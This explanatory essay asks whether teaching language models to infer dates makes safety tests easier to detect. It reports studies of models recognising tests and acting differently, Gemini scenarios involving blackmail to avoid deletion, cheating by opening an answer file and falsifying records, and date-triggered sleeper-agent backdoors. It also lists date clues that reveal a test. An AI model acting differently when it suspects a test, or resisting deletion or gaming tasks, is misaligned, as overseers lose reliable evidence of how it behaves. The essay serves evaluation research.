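A model that can work out today's date can also notice when a test gets the date wrong. Andon Labs' *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore* describes a case from September 2025. The company, which tests models in simulated businesses, had set its scenario in August 2026 so that it could reuse the scenario on later models. But OpenAI's API gave GPT-5 mini the date 17 September 2025. In its reasoning, the model noted the conflict and considered asking whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026". It also began to question other details, such as how easily suppliers accepted payment by email.

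Developers test models before release to find out how they will behave afterwards. The tests are less useful if a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Training a model to estimate dates might make this problem worse, but it might also correct mistakes about the date that distort tests.

### Situational awareness

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, and can recognise which of those stages it is in. This knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself.

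They explain the last condition with an analogy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt. Perry's professor, who knew that the meeting started at noon but didn't know that it was already noon, lacked the same kind of knowledge about time.

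A model may likewise have learned that developers usually release models some months after the training data end. To use this fact, it has to infer that it is such a model, that its own data end in, say, June 2026, and that today's date is therefore probably August 2026 or later. The date also helps a model infer its stage of development. Good evidence that the current date is June 2027 would suggest that its developer has already released it, though it could still be in a test, since researchers test released models too.

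Berglund and colleagues thought that the base models of 2023 had at most weak situational awareness, so they tested one of its prerequisites. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German", and then asked how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model had to recall the description and act on it. Models failed when each description appeared in only one wording, but they often succeeded after training on 300 paraphrases of each. Larger models did better. A model that estimates the date from what it learned in training about release schedules has to do something similar, because the conversation doesn't mention those schedules.

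The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, directly tests this kind of self-knowledge, including what a model knows about its own training cutoff. In one of its seven components, a model reads short texts and judges whether they come from a test or from real use. Later models can still get such questions wrong. OpenAI reports, for example, that during training its o3 model answered incorrectly when asked whether a question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". More recent benchmarks focus on whether models can tell tests from real use, and they use whole conversations instead of short excerpts.

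### The worry, step by step

The argument against teaching models to estimate dates has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A model that can date its inputs can tell old or artificial test material from current use.
2. A model that can tell them apart could behave differently in each.
3. Better dating could therefore make safety tests less informative.

The evidence for the first premise is strong if it means only that models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart, such as whether someone seemed to need the output for a real task. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that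 company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 on a different set of transcripts.

These scores partly reflect factors unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. All six models in that comparison judged Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use.

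A model's ability to tell tests from real use doesn't depend on the wording of a question. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using only the activations inside six models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models distinguish the two kinds of prompt better.

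There is much less evidence that models recognise tests by their dates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 99% to 100% of those from six kinds of conventional test as tests, compared with 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so it didn't need to work out a date to recognise these tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or users trying out the model.

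The Andon Labs case shows that a date can still be a clue that the model is being tested, but OpenAI supplied one of the two conflicting dates, so the model only had to compare them. Spotting a test that used old material and stated no date would take more skill, and the clue would be weaker because real users often paste in old documents.

### Acting differently in a test

The second premise is true of some models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

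A model's awareness of being tested may explain only part of its good behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic concluded that the awareness explained part of the model's improvement over them.

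Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. The evidence in Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* comes from three sets of invented scenarios. In one, a model playing an office assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. In another, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could cheat by opening the file containing the answer. The third contained 40 tasks with ethical conflicts, such as completing patient records before an audit when some data were missing.

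When its reasoning clearly described the scenario as artificial, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. The researchers then sorted these cases by how Gemini described the scenario in its reasoning.

| Gemini's description of the scenario | Unethical behaviour compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a violation | Avoided |
| A test of safety or ethics | Less |
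| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Sometimes the descriptions were mixed. In one case Gemini identified the task as "a classic AI ethics test", but still manipulated the data while calling it "an incredibly clever puzzle".

These associations don't prove that treating the task as a puzzle caused the bad behaviour. Gemini may have leaned towards the unethical action first and described the task as a puzzle afterwards. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely, because developers judge the model by its actions, so the excuse wouldn't help it. The finding also covers only one family of models. Still, it contradicts the common assumption that a test shows a model at its best. If some models behave worse in scenarios they recognise as artificial, test results may overstate the risk in real use as well as understate it.

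OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. During one stage of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of its safety-test responses that mentioned safety testing rose from 2% to about 21%. In many of those tests, the model misbehaved about as often as before or more often. In a test about falsifying records, later training cut misbehaviour from 95% to under 1%, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 55% to 3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing such reasoning down.

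### Behaviour tied to a date

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently depending on the year stated in the prompt, and the difference persisted through later safety training. A developer who tested such a model with only one year in the prompt could miss the difference.

In *Future events as backdoor triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to behave differently when shown news from after their training data ended. A model can only do this if it can distinguish later events from those it learned about, which is the same skill it needs to date a recent document. Safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

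In both studies, the researchers deliberately gave the models this behaviour. The studies show that the behaviour is possible and that safety training may not remove it, but they do not show that ordinary training produces it. An attacker who could alter a model's training could also use a simple code word as the trigger, so keeping models bad at inferring dates would give little protection against such an attacker.

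Betley and colleagues found a less deliberate effect in December 2025. They fine-tuned a model on narrow period material, such as outdated names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it belonged to that period. Training a model to date documents using old letters carries the same risk, so the developer should check afterwards that the model still places itself in the present, especially if it has also learned to write in the style of the letters.

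### When better dating would matter

The argument's conclusion depends on whether dating adds to the clues a model already has. Dating adds almost nothing for an exam question that GPT-5.2 recognises 99% of the time, but it could matter more when developers have removed the obvious clues from a test.

Williams and colleagues built such a test from real ChatGPT conversations by cutting each one off after a user's message and having a model write a new reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, so by this measure the method solves the problem of recognisable tests.

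But in that comparison GPT-5.2 was replying to conversations from its own period of use, so their age couldn't reveal that it was being tested. A developer who uses the method before a release has to give the new model conversations from an older model's users. Suppose the new model's training data ends in June 2026 and a conversation is from April. A model that dates text well could infer that the conversation is older than its own training cutoff, and so can't be happening now. The developer can avoid this by choosing conversations from after the cutoff, which is easier if the model is released ten months after the cutoff than if it is released two months after.

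Simulated tests, in which another model invents the scenario and plays the user and the tools, still contain many other clues. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model criticise drafts of each step and choose the most realistic one. They then showed the same model a finished test next to a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

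| Tested model | Test chosen, ordinary method | Test chosen, after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved tests were therefore easy to recognise. Dates may have contributed, because some of the real transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. A model might have learned that chats in that older style are usually real. Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't test this, but a comparison with recent transcripts would help rule it out.

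For now, better dating of documents would probably make few tests easier for a model to recognise. This could change as developers remove other clues that it is being tested. A commenter on the Andon Labs post points out that they can't remove every clue, because a released model will usually have internet access and can look up the date, and a tester in 2025 can't build a convincing internet from 2026. A model could therefore treat missing or inconsistent search results as a sign that it is still in testing, even if nobody had taught it to date documents.

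### The case for teaching the skill

Safety tests are also less informative when a model is bad at inferring dates. Gemini has treated real search results as simulated because their dates seemed too late. If a model does this during a safety test, its behaviour may reflect a mistake about the year, and the tester could wrongly attribute it to the model's values.

The same mistake could harm users. Gemini misbehaved more often when its reasoning described a scenario as a simulation, so a model that takes a real company's 2026 records for fiction might be more willing to falsify them. Nobody has tested whether this mistake leads to such misbehavior. Google DeepMind's scenarios were fictional, and when Gemini doubted real news, it usually gave a reasonable answer anyway. But the risk would affect ordinary use, which involves far more conversations than testing.

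A model that is good at inferring dates should also recognize that a wrong date doesn't prove it is being tested. Suppose 1% of a model's conversations are tests, and conflicting dates appear in half of the tests and 2% of real conversations, mostly because of outdated system prompts. By Bayes's rule, seeing a conflict raises the probability of a test from 1% to only 20%, so an outdated prompt or a similar accident is still four times as likely. A model that initially gave tests a 30% probability would reach 91% from the same evidence. Training with a realistic share of false dates could therefore make a model less likely to mistake real use for a test.

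The strongest reason for caution is that one of the two possible errors is harder to notice. Users notice and complain when a model calls a real article fake. But if a model behaves well only until its release, testing won't reveal the problem, which Berglund and colleagues call a silent failure. They add that the most dangerous cases also require a model to have harmful goals and the ability to plan over a long period. Someone who thinks such models are likely has good reason to withhold any skill that helps them recognise a test, even slightly.

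Withholding this skill would still be a weak defence, because models recognise most tests without it. It would also make models less useful in every conversation that depends on the date. A more direct defence is to train models not to act on what they recognise. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents about helping evaluators learn how a model really behaves. In the best results, this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. The hardest case is a model that has learned to hide its behaviour, because it might also pretend to cooperate. If the method works on such models, developers could teach models to infer the date with much less concern.

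### Dates in a good test

Evaluators can start by using recent material and making everything in a test consistent with a single date, including the system prompt, the computer's clock, file timestamps, emails and search results. Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate software tools in tests based on their company's coding work. When the simulating model could use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access, another model picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. In tests of whether models cheat on tasks, Anthropic found that supplying real system prompts, tools and code raised the share that seemed more realistic than real use from 4.6% to 32.8%.

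Recent conversations also predict behaviour better than older ones. When Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic from shortly before each release, their predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 when they used the older WildChat conversations. Age is only one possible reason for the difference, since the two collections also have different users and WildChat lacks newer tools.

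Using the current date makes a test harder to repeat. Andon Labs considered replacing its scenario's date with today's, but decided against it because later models would then face a different test. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports that changing only the date in the system prompt changed some answers from six open models on four ordinary benchmarks. Switching between two plausible dates flipped a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3%, about as many as changing how many questions were processed at once. Overall scores moved by only about two points, because most of the flips cancelled out. None of the 11 testing tools checked in the paper fixes the date by default.

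Fixing and reporting a scenario's date makes a run repeatable, but a later model's training data may cover events after that date. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing the scenario with relative dates, such as "invoice sent three days ago", and having software fill in actual dates before each run. Recording the date used lets anyone repeat that run exactly, and evaluators can still choose a suitable date for each later model. Running the scenario on several dates would show how much of any difference between models is due to the date alone.

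Evaluators should also measure what date a model is working from. It is best to ask after the model has finished the task, in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect its behaviour. Evaluators should ask several questions, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a system prompt could change the year a model named while barely changing its verb tenses. They could ask for today's date, then for something that depends on it, such as how long until a passport expires, and finally for the probability that the conversation is a test.

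An evaluator can test whether dates affect behaviour by running the same scenario with consistent dates and with one date that deliberately conflicts with the others. Suppose a model falsifies records in 12 of 100 runs with consistent dates and in 30 of 100 with the conflict. The 12% is the better estimate of how often it would falsify records in ordinary use. If the extra cases come mainly from runs in which the model named the wrong year or gave a high probability to being in a test, the cause is probably date confusion, which better training on dates could reduce.
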